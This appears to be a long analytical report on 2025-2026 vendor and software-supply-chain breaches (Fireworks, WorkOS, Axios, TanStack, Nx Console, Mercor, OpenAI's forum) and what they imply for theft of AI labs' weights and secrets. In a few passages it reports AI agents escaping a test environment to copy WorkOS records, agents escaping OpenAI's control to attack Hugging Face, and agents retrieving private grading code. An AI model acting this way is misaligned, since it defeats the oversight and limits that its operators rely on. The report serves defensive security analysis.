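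Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for software developers, published even less. Its chief technology officer reported on 1 November, in *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), that an attacker had read the environment variables of a "subset of organizations". Allam said the company had blocked the method of attack and emailed the owners of every affected account.

Railway, another hosting company, disclosed more. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) estimate that the attacker obtained variables from at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000. They believe the attacker wanted keys for AI services to sell to people doing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If so, buyers could use the stolen keys to copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions, without access to its weights.

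**Fireworks AI.** Fireworks, which runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second intrusion on 24 October, which came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Many Fireworks customers had probably never heard of this provider, which was their supplier's supplier.

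Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, as David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, sets out:

- Uber lost driver's licence data from a cloud environment it had built for Fireworks. The intruder used the vendor's valid credentials, and Uber's alerts did not go off.
- Notion found that the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI assistant. They came from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, and most could not be linked to a particular customer.
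- Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding-agent sessions. The records contained credentials, which led to the appearance of a tampered extension among those Cursor offers its users.

David, a security engineer, notes that nobody has confirmed that one intruder was behind all three. The transcripts most closely resemble what a lab might lose through an assistant, because an employee who asks for help with a research plan puts the plan into the transcript.

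Customers of Qubole, a data-processing company, had set up their AWS environments to trust Qubole's account, and the attack on them used this trust rather than OAuth grants. In *Trusted by Default* (2026), Morrow, Johnstone and Read report seeing someone use credentials from that account between 14 and 26 October to enter several customers' environments and collect secrets and stored data. This kind of trust can give a thief direct access to a customer's cloud systems, so it is potentially more dangerous to a lab than a token for one employee's email.

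An intruder at WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies' products, reached only an internal sales tool. The tool held contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS found no sign of access to the systems that handle logins, where a break-in could in principle have affected many of those products.

The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped its test environment while a security researcher was testing its hacking skills, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. WorkOS relies mostly on the researcher's word that the data was deleted and never shared. The agent first gained access on 25 October. WorkOS noticed five days later, after the agent had retrieved records in bulk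 and an employee had spotted unusually heavy use of a connected system.

### The cases compared

The last column runs from the first known access to the first public notice, except where the table gives a different starting point.

| Case | First foothold | What the vendor held | Customers affected | What the intruder took | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 2024 | Customers' own logins, mostly from infostealers | Customers' data sets | About 165 organisations notified | Business and personal records | About six weeks |
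| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account | Tokens for Salesforce, email and other services | More than 700 organisations, potentially | Sales and support records, some containing credentials | 18 days from the first thefts to Google's report |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Context.ai's AWS environment | Tokens for users' work accounts | A "limited subset" of Vercel's customers | Environment variables | Three to seven weeks |
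| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Fireworks' internal credentials | Customers' keys, data sets and models | A "limited number", including Uber, Notion and Cursor | Keys, billing records, data sets and incomplete model weights | Told Uber after three days and Notion after 27 |
| WorkOS, 2026 | An internal sales tool | Sales and support records | Not disclosed | Contact details and excerpts of conversations | Eight days |
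| Northflank, 2026 | Not disclosed | Environment variables | Not disclosed; all told to assume exposure | Environment variables | About two hours after the first alert |
| Trigger.dev, 2026 | Not disclosed | Environment variables | A "subset of organizations" | Environment variables | Not disclosed |

Most of these intruders took credentials or data that contained them. The vendor's data was often less valuable to them than the access it gave to other systems. This fits the threat model for a lab, in which a thief searches one employee's documents for a way into the research environment.

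Most disclosures also came too late to prevent misuse. Read and McCarthy examined two stolen business keys that they could trace to one of the October vendor breaches. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. A few days later, someone used one of them to send about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours. Even Northflank's two-hour warning would have come too late to prevent those first tests, and Notion heard from Fireworks nine days after the second intrusion.

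A lab may not learn of a vendor's breach in time to act, so it has to limit in advance what each vendor can access. Late notice matters most for research secrets because, unlike keys, they cannot be replaced once stolen.

### Whether an AI lab was among the victims

None of these companies named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an organisation whose data the intruders took. OpenAI appears in the Vercel case only because it had issued the leaked key and warned the customer. Railway's first notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), published on 21 October, linked the attack to a series aimed at AI inference providers, the companies that run models for others. Railway asked those providers to cancel its customers' keys but did not name the providers.

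WorkOS is the most suggestive case. In a headline for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) described it as the company that guards the login for OpenAI and Anthropic. If both were customers, WorkOS's sales records may have included names of their staff or excerpts from support conversations, which could make a later phishing message more convincing. WorkOS has not said whose records the agent copied, and sales records are far removed from either lab's research.

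Of the companies known to have lost data, Cursor has the closest ties to an AI lab, because it now shares an owner with xAI. But the records the intruder reached came from coding-agent sessions, and nothing published connects them to xAI's own models. The incomplete weights taken from Fireworks belonged to a limited number of customer accounts that the company has not identified.

No large lab appears in these accounts, but that is only weak evidence that none was affected. Most of Drift's 700 customers never made a public statement, and Vercel and Trigger.dev did not say how many customers were affected. A lab whose token was stolen but never used might have had no legal duty to disclose the theft and little reason to do so voluntarily.

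### Limits of breach reports as evidence

These cases show that an attacker can use a connected tool to get into a customer's corporate accounts, but they provide much less evidence about whether the attacker could then reach model weights. The attacker at Vercel, a hosting company, got from an employee's Google account to customers' secrets, but Vercel had stored those secrets where an internal account could read them. A lab would be harder to rob if it had put its weights behind hardware keys and approval by several people, rather than only promising to.

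The reports also don't show how often such breaches happen. Read and McCarthy list 12 companies that disclosed incidents in about a month, but calculating a rate also requires the number of similar companies that had no breach. Twelve companies would be 12% of 100 comparable platforms, but only 0.6% of 2,000. Nobody has published the total, and the list omits companies that have not discovered their breaches.

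Unreported breaches probably differ from the public ones. Vercel's customer received a warning because a key had leaked, and Northflank's customers noticed strangers using their AI accounts. Criminals who sell or spend what they steal tend to give themselves away like this. A state that wanted a lab's training methods could read the documents and leave everything else untouched. Public reports may therefore underrepresent thieves who want research secrets rather than money.

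Companies also write these accounts themselves, often within days and when they may face lawsuits. Several have had to correct or extend them. Context.ai investigated in March and discovered the likely token theft in April. Trend Micro, an outside company, also revised its account of the Vercel incident. It moved the start date from June 2024 to February 2026, which cut its estimate of the intruder's stay from 22 months to about two. Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models or data sets in its first bulletin, but by 9 November its investigators had found that the attacker had reached both.

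## Compromised coding tools and packages on engineers' machines

In the Context.ai and Salesloft thefts, attackers took tokens from a vendor's servers. Malware inside a company's own engineering systems can collect similar access directly. This happened in spring 2026 at OpenAI, the French AI lab Mistral and the code-hosting company GitHub. The malware arrived in free software that engineers, or the automated systems that build their products, had installed during routine work. The software that first let the attackers in was unrelated to AI, so it remains unclear how much AI tools add to the danger.

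### Why an engineer's machine is worth attacking

An engineer's computer holds copies of the code she works on and credentials that let her tools fetch more code, publish software and start jobs on cloud servers. Attackers tampered with a product from Nx, a company whose free tools help developers manage large collections of code. In the company's *Postmortem*, Hsu (2026) reports that the malware looked for tokens for GitHub and the npm package registry, keys for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and private keys for logging in to other machines. It also sought the contents of the password manager 1Password if the user had it unlocked. At an AI lab, such credentials might give access to training code or, if the lab's controls are loose, to storage in the research environment.

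Engineers' machines also run a lot of code that nobody at the company wrote. Much of it comes in packages, which are code that developers publish for others to use in their own programs. Packages often depend on other packages, so one install command can fetch code from dozens of people the engineer has never heard of. Code editors also have extensions, which add features much as browser add-ons do.

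Raphael Silva, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told The Hacker News (2026) that every popular extension marketplace turns on automatic updates by default. This default is useful because most developers never update anything by hand and would otherwise keep running old code with known flaws. But the marketplaces impose no waiting period between releasing an update and installing it, so anyone who takes over a publisher's account can send code straight to every machine where the extension updates automatically.

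Context.ai put Vercel at risk only after an employee signed up for it and accepted its permissions, but an engineer can install a tampered package just by running the same command as the day before.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

Axios is a free package that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it more than 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. CPO Magazine reports that in late March 2026 attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers and published malicious versions, which stayed available for about three hours. Security experts have attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

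OpenAI was one of many organisations that downloaded a malicious version of Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that this happened on 31 March in an automated GitHub workflow that prepares the company's Mac apps for release, not on an employee's laptop. The workflow had access to the certificate that marks ChatGPT's desktop app, the coding agent Codex and the web browser Atlas as genuine OpenAI products. With that certificate, a thief could have made a malicious program look like one of them.

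OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the workflow loaded it. The company replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their apps. It attributed the incident to its own settings, which had let the workflow pick up newly published code automatically.

The notice doesn't mention research code or weights, and a stolen certificate would have threatened OpenAI's users more than its research. But the attackers did get code to run inside an AI lab's systems through a broad attack on a common package, apparently before putting any effort into targeting OpenAI in particular. If the attribution is right, the attackers were backed by a state.

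### The TanStack packages at OpenAI

TanStack is a collection of free packages for building web applications. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The versions were released through TanStack's own publishing system with valid proof of origin, so users had no practical way to tell them from real releases, as Hsu points out.

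The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. The security company Socket says the campaign began on 29 April and suspects that a criminal group called TeamPCP is behind it, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026).

The malware reached two employee devices in OpenAI's corporate environment. In its notice of 13 May, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its intellectual property was compromised. It also said it had observed unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and confirmed that the malware had taken credentials from those repositories. These statements seem hard to reconcile at first, because a company's source code is normally part of its intellectual property.

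Both statements can be true if the malware searched the repositories but copied only the credentials. OpenAI says the thieves got "limited credential material" and no other information or code. This is plausible, since the malware was designed to collect credentials rather than the code around them. On this reading, "compromised" means copied or altered, and intellectual property does not include passwords.

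The reliability of the denial depends on how well OpenAI could see what left the two machines. Logs on a code-hosting service can record which repositories an account opened, but they are less useful for determining what a program did with copies already on a laptop. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, but it published the notice within two days of the attack and did not describe the firm's evidence. It also did not say what the repositories were for, so outsiders cannot tell whether they held research code.

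They did hold signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Judging by the version numbers in OpenAI's two notices, the Mac certificate exposed in May had replaced the one the company retired three days before the attack. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun rolling out stricter settings for installing packages, including a minimum age for new releases, but the two devices did not have them yet.

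This attack completed an equivalent of the first two of the five steps from a vendor to the weights, since a break-in at a supplier put malware in the lab's corporate environment. The third step would have required at least one of the stolen credentials to give access to the research environment. OpenAI found no misuse of those credentials but has not said what they could have given access to.

### Mistral's account and the sellers' claim

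The same campaign also spread through Mistral to its customers. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to one developer's device. The attack led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to call Mistral's models from their own programs. These versions stayed online for roughly three hours on each of two registries. The JavaScript versions could not run because they relied on a missing file, but the Python version worked and collected credentials from customers' Linux machines.

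The advisory reports no impact on Mistral's "global infrastructure" and marks the investigation as closed on 14 May, three days after the attack.

An account using TeamPCP's name then went on a criminal forum to sell what it said was Mistral's internal code. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes a listing of about 450 repositories, or 5 gigabytes, for $25,000. The seller said the repositories covered training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the software that runs the models, and future projects, and threatened to publish everything if no buyer came forward within a week.

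The post contained no samples or other proof. It included repository names, such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", which Hackread thought consistent with a company's internal work. The names make the claim somewhat more believable, but the seller could have invented them or copied a list of them without copying the code.

Mistral confirmed part of the story in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It said the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, which goes further than the advisory. It also said that the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, its users' data or its research and testing environments.

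| Question | Sellers' claim | Mistral's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Did attackers get into systems that hold code? | Yes | Yes, a codebase management system |
| How much did they take? | About 450 repositories, 5 gigabytes | No figure |
| Did it include the most important code? | Yes, including training code | No, nothing from the core repositories |
| Did they reach the research environment? | Not addressed directly | No |

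The dispute is therefore mainly about what the attackers copied, and it depends on what Mistral counts as core. Mistral might not count a repository of fine-tuning scripts as core, but a rival could still learn from it. If the sellers told the truth about the archive's size, it was far too small to hold a leading model's weights, though it could hold a great many research secrets.

The $25,000 price is a poor guide to the archive's value. It is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model's training methods, but it may have been low because the code was unimportant, because the sellers didn't have it, or because few buyers would risk dealing in stolen code. TechRadar presents the theft of the 450 repositories as a fact, but the public evidence supports only the claim that attackers got into a system where Mistral manages code.

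### From TanStack to GitHub by way of Nx Console

The attack on GitHub took a longer route, which Hsu has reconstructed. On 11 May, 77 minutes after the malicious TanStack packages appeared, a contributor to Nx installed one while working on another organisation's project. That project had a rule against installing very new packages, but its older installation software ignored the rule without warning. Within 74 seconds, the malware had stolen the contributor's GitHub token and used it.

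TanStack's compromise became public that night. Nx checked its own repositories and found nothing wrong, but did not realise that a contributor's machine was infected. Somebody used the stolen token again on 15 and 16 May with different software. Hsu thinks this could mean the first thief had sold the token or a second person had joined in.

On 18 May the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. The extension had 2.2 million installs and a verified publisher's badge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. Nx already required a second person to approve releases of its main products but had neglected to require this for Nx Console. The upload passed Microsoft's automatic checks.

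A maintainer happened to read the email that Microsoft's marketplace sends after every upload, and knew that nobody had planned a release. The malicious version was live there for 18 minutes, from 12:30 to 12:48 UTC. It stayed up about twice as long on Open VSX, a second marketplace that sends no such email.

One of the machines that installed it belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub detected the infection the same day, isolated the device and began replacing its most important credentials. The attackers claimed to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories, a number that GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls "directionally consistent" with the company's findings. The repositories contained proprietary source code and internal configuration data, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026).

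Nobody knows how many other machines the extension infected. Microsoft counted 28 installs, while Nx recorded about 6,000 activations, or times the malicious version started up. One machine can account for several activations, so 6,000 is probably too high. But Hsu suggests that Microsoft's count may leave out updates to existing installs, which would make 28 far too low. If only 28 machines had run the malicious version, it would be a remarkable coincidence that one belonged to a GitHub employee with access to thousands of repositories. Even 6,000 machines would be less than 0.3% of the extension's total installs.

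GitHub matters to AI labs because many developers keep private code there. The company found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' own repositories, but some of the internal repositories contain customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. On 26 May, GitHub replaced the key that proves the origin of updates to GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that customers run on their own machines.

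TeamPCP and another group, Lapsus$, reportedly offered the stolen code for $95,000, and GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that TeamPCP has released a sample. GitGuardian warns that attackers can search private code for flaws that no outsider has had the chance to report, and that recent AI models make this easier. A serious flaw in GitHub's software could expose its customers' private code, including that of AI labs. GitGuardian describes this as a future risk.

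The theft of GitHub's repositories came less than a week after the release of the TanStack packages. Banning TanStack from all of GitHub's own machines would not have prevented the theft, because the package that started the attack ran on the computer of a contributor to someone else's product.

### Coding agents' files and OpenCode's stored keys

The Hacker News reports that the Nx Console malware could collect configurations for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Neither Hsu's list nor Infosecurity Magazine's mentions them, so this detail comes from outside reporting rather than from Nx Console's developer.

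A coding agent's configuration can help a thief because it may name the services the agent connects to and, in some set-ups, include keys for them. If the agent connects to a lab's documents or project tracker, a thief could use its tokens for those services to find research plans.

The attackers also took advantage of how common AI tools have become. A researcher at OX Security told The Hacker News that the malicious code was disguised as a routine task for setting up MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. A developer used to seeing such tasks would have little reason to look closely at another.

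In October 2026 an intruder directly targeted AI keys stored by the company behind OpenCode. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that had about 13 million monthly users by July, according to its founder. The company also runs Console, a service that lets teams share access to AI models. Console stores a team's keys and attaches them to requests, so individual members never see them. This keeps the keys off engineers' laptops, where malware like that in Nx Console might find them, but it puts many customers' keys in one place.

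The intrusion happened on the night of 16 October, and OpenCode confirmed it the next day. In a public post and an email to customers, both quoted by Poireault (2026) in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the company described unauthorised access to an old system it was about to retire and warned that keys for outside providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic "may have been exposed". The incident affected 1.4% of Console's users. The company has not said how many people use Console, and applying that percentage to all 13 million OpenCode users would greatly overstate the damage.

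Several customers reported suspicious charges, according to *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* (Claessens, 2026), so at least some thieves seem to have used the keys. OpenCode linked the attack to large-scale distillation, which Railway also suspected was the motive for its own breach the same month.

Dax Raad, a co-founder of the company, said that the breach involved only Console, not OpenCode. This greatly limits the harm, because a tampered version of OpenCode would have run on developers' machines with permission to read their files and run commands, as the tampered Nx Console did.

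### Whether AI tools add anything new

The three spring incidents were largely ordinary supply-chain attacks, which would have happened even if nobody had ever connected an AI tool to anything. If OpenAI had banned every AI assistant in 2025, its build system would still have downloaded Axios and its engineers would still have installed TanStack. The TanStack packages also led to a breach at Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers got into its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

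The OpenCode breach is different, because Console exists only to share access to AI models.

| Incident | What the attackers tampered with or entered | What was specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | A general-purpose web package | Nothing reported |
| TanStack | General-purpose web packages | The attack spread through Mistral's packages for calling its models |
| Nx Console | An editor extension for managing code | The disguise as an AI set-up task and the reported search for Claude Code files |
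| OpenCode Console | A service for sharing AI keys | The keys, and the suspected plan to use them for distillation |

A coding agent may also add little to what malware already running on a laptop can reach. Both run with the engineer's permissions, so the malware can usually open the same files without the agent's help. The main exception is access the engineer would not otherwise have kept on the machine. For example, an engineer who reads her company's documents in a browser might store no lasting token for them until she connects an agent.

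Coding agents could also make infections more frequent, because an agent may install packages more often than an engineer would and check each one less carefully. None of the spring incidents provides evidence of this. Hsu describes a contributor running the install command, and the notices from OpenAI and Mistral do not say what started the download on their employees' machines.

Coding agents are software that engineers install, often as packages or extensions that update automatically, so attackers can tamper with them as they did with Nx Console. In the autumn, after attackers stole credentials through Fireworks, a tampered extension appeared among those that Cursor offers its users. Attackers had already altered LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to AI models, in an incident that affected the training-data supplier Mercor. Each new AI tool therefore adds another publisher to the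 already very long list that a lab has to trust.

The objection is a good reason not to blame the spring attacks on AI tools, but it is no reason for a lab to feel safer. Attackers used ordinary packages to get malicious code into systems at two AI labs within six weeks, while none of the companies in the vendor breaches described earlier has named a large lab among its victims. A lab that vetted every AI assistant but let its engineers install packages freely would leave open the route that attackers have more clearly used.

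## What intruders have reached at AI labs and their suppliers

OpenAI and Mistral both had intruders in their systems after the TanStack attack, and neither reported losing model weights. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), likewise found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It was a summary of existing evidence, not an investigation of breaches, so it could not have included a theft that nobody had made public.

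The two leaks that RAND mentioned in 2024 do not contradict this finding, because neither required a break-in. In both, someone who was allowed to have the weights passed them on. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers before a copy appeared online in 2023. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. The Mistral leak does show the risk of letting another company hold a copy.

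The breaches disclosed in 2026 at Vercel, GitHub, Mistral and OpenAI have not led to a confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights. But intruders have taken some weights. In October, an attacker took incomplete weights from some customers' accounts at Fireworks AI. These were probably customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download, and an incomplete file may not run.

Intruders have had more success with the other things a thief might want from a lab.

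### OpenAI's internal messages, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of the company's technologies. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public only found out in July 2024 from a New York Times report, summarised in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). OpenAI did not alert the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, and did not think the hacker worked for a foreign government.

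According to the Times, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The messages were still valuable because employees had discussed new technology in them. Morris does not explain how the hacker got in, so the case is not evidence for or against connected tools as a way in. But an assistant with permission to read staff chat could expose the same conversations.

OpenAI did not disclose the intrusion publicly because the hacker had stolen no customer data, according to TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relays the Times's reporting. By that reasoning, a company could lose its most valuable research without telling anyone outside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, responded with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024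 and says the memo was not the reason.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI's customer records

Mixpanel provided web analytics for the site where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had gained access to part of its systems and exported a data set. It gave OpenAI a copy of the data on 25 November, and OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly the next day.

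The data could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). It contained no passwords, keys, login tokens, prompts or answers. OpenAI first described the people affected as users of its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. In December it clarified that some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site were also affected.

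The attacker therefore got none of the four assets. The data could help someone write a convincing phishing message, and OpenAI warned customers about this. It also stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for them.

The harm was small mainly because Mixpanel held little data worth stealing. Its software tracked visitors to a website. If OpenAI had used an outside analytics tool to record what researchers typed into an internal assistant, a similar break-in could have exposed unpublished work. The 16 days before OpenAI received the data set would then have mattered much more.

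### Mercor and the labs' training data

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, had far more sensitive information about AI labs. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A supplier of such data usually has to know which skills a lab wants its models to learn and how the experts should judge an answer. A rival could use that information to produce similar data.

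Mercor's breach came through LiteLLM, the free package for calling AI models. TeamPCP, the group that Socket suspects of the TanStack attack, published two malicious versions in late March 2026. It had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said thousands of companies were affected.

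The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web breaks the claim down, drawing on court filings and the hackers' own statements:

| Claimed material | Size | Whose secrets it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | About 3 terabytes | Mercor's contractors |
| Source code for Mercor's platform | 939 gigabytes | Mercor, and possibly its customers |
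| User database | 211 gigabytes | Mercor's contractors and customers |

Nearly three-quarters of the claimed haul is video and identity documents, which would harm the people in them but be of little use to a rival lab. Size is a poor guide to the value of the rest, because a lab's instructions for judging answers might fit into a few pages. Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets, which could easily contain such instructions.

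It is less certain than some headlines suggest that any lab's methods leaked. The Next Web, relaying a report in Wired, says the breach may have exposed how labs select data, instruct the people who label it and plan their training. Nolan describes the reports about customers' data sets and secret projects as unconfirmed, and says it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer questions about the group's claims.

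Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Meta's pause is the best sign that the breach put something important at risk, since a lab that stops its supply of training data harms its own work. But Meta gave no public explanation and may have paused as a precaution before it knew what the hackers had.

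LiteLLM is AI software, so this case is close to one in which a thief steals a lab's research secrets through a compromised AI tool. But the tool was running at Mercor, a supplier, so a lab could ban LiteLLM from all its own machines and still lose its data methods. The breach could also expose several competing labs at once, because they all bought from Mercor.

### Anthropic's Mythos model and a contractor's access

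Information from the Mercor breach reportedly helped a group of outsiders use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies and non-profits because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix more than 270 flaws in Firefox.

A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gave others unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The worker had first reached the model using some existing access to Anthropic's services. The group guessed the model's online location from what it knew about Anthropic's naming habits, and some of that knowledge came from the stolen Mercor data.

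Two outside companies therefore played a part. Mercor's data made the model easier to find, and the contractor's access let the group use it. The facts Tom's Hardware reports support this account, but not its stronger claim that a breach at LiteLLM led to one at Mercor, which led to one at Anthropic. The contractor's access was probably more important than Mercor's data, because knowing where a model is does not help much if the service requires a valid account.

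The group gained access to an unreleased model, and perhaps to several, but there is no report that it got any weights. It reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. This kept the harm small, but it also suggests that such misuse can be hard to detect, because a request for a website looks like ordinary use, while a request for help with hacking might have set off an alarm. A more ambitious group could have asked about the model's abilities through similarly ordinary requests.

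No AI integration was involved here either, as far as the reporting shows. A person had a login through the contractor, and a review of connected apps would not have found that login.

### From OpenAI's user forum to its internal code

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got into OpenAI's main internal code repository through its public user forum. They reported their findings to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Their account dates the break-in to 25 July, and other news reports also place it in July, but *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates these events to June.

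OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, discussion software from another company. A flaw in Discourse let researchers into the forum's server, where they found login tokens. OpenAI had set up the forum to use its own login system, and the tokens, some of which belonged to OpenAI employees, also worked for ChatGPT.

In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts this way. To prove their access, they then used one employee's Codex coding agent to propose adding their team's name to a documentation file in the internal repository. OpenAI did not accept the change.

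The break-in came through Discourse, which is forum software, not an AI integration. It mattered because Discourse shared a login system with accounts that could open sensitive code. Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that a break-in at any other service using the same login would have had the same result. To know its exposure, a lab therefore has to list every outside product that accepts its staff login, including ordinary ones such as forums and help desks.

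The researchers reached the code through an AI tool, Codex, which the employee had connected to GitHub. They believed the hijacked accounts could also have given them access to many other connected services. Codex is OpenAI's own product, so there was no outside AI vendor to break into, but OpenAI lost part of that advantage by letting an outside forum hold tokens that also gave access to Codex.

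According to Deutscher, people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese account of the same story by 张, adds that the code is important for making models faster and more efficient, and that the repository does not contain weights. These sources are anonymous, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how close outsiders had come to valuable code.

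Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. The researchers say they proved their access without learning anything sensitive. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *Claude帮黑客攻进OpenAI* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that they read files in the repository through ChatGPT and stopped once they confirmed they could reach sensitive material. OpenAI said its review of GitHub found only limited reads of repository metadata and code changes, according to 张. All three accounts are consistent with a brief look at a small part of the repository, though a thief would have had no reason to stop there.

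The case is therefore strong evidence that an outsider could reach research secrets at a leading lab, but it does not show that anyone stole them. The researchers did not try to reach the research environment through the same employee accounts, so it is unknown whether that was possible.

**OpenAI's response.** OpenAI attributed the incident to a problem in Discourse and another in its own permissions. 金融界 reports that it limited what forum logins could access and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Deutscher writes that OpenAI's fix came within 14 hours of the researchers' report. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

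That payment covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side because, as Trent points out, the forum was outside the scope of the bounty programme. Outside researchers were therefore not promised a reward for testing the product the Hacktron team had used to get in. Later, on 6 November, OpenAI announced that Hacktron would help it examine the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

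Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) describes these as concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it keeps sensitive systems protected. The five people Reuters cited were describing a much smaller company, so their account does not show how many employees could open the main repository in 2026. If many could, a thief would have had many accounts to target.

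The Hacktron team used Anthropic's Claude to write the attack code. An older version failed, but a new one succeeded within about a day of its release. Trent reports that the whole campaign, which covered related flaws at several companies, cost less than $3,000 in AI use. Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the team as three ordinary people with AI subscriptions and said other attackers were more capable. On RAND's scale, a professional looking for easy targets has a budget of up to $10,000 and so could have afforded the campaign. Such an attacker might still have lacked the skill, since all three members of the Hacktron team work in security for a living.

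About two weeks before the Hacktron break-in, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The two incidents led OpenAI to move a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, according to 张. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "AI #195" (November 2026), OpenAI also said that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. These agents were already running inside the company, so they did not have to get in through a vendor or a staff account. Their success suggests OpenAI's internal barriers were weaker that summer than its published descriptions implied.

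### The cases by asset

The table adds the TanStack and Fireworks incidents to the five cases above. "None reported" means that no public account mentions a loss, though one may have occurred.

| Case | Way in | Model weights | Research secrets | Credentials | Use of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Not explained | None reported | Taken: details of its technologies | None reported | None reported |
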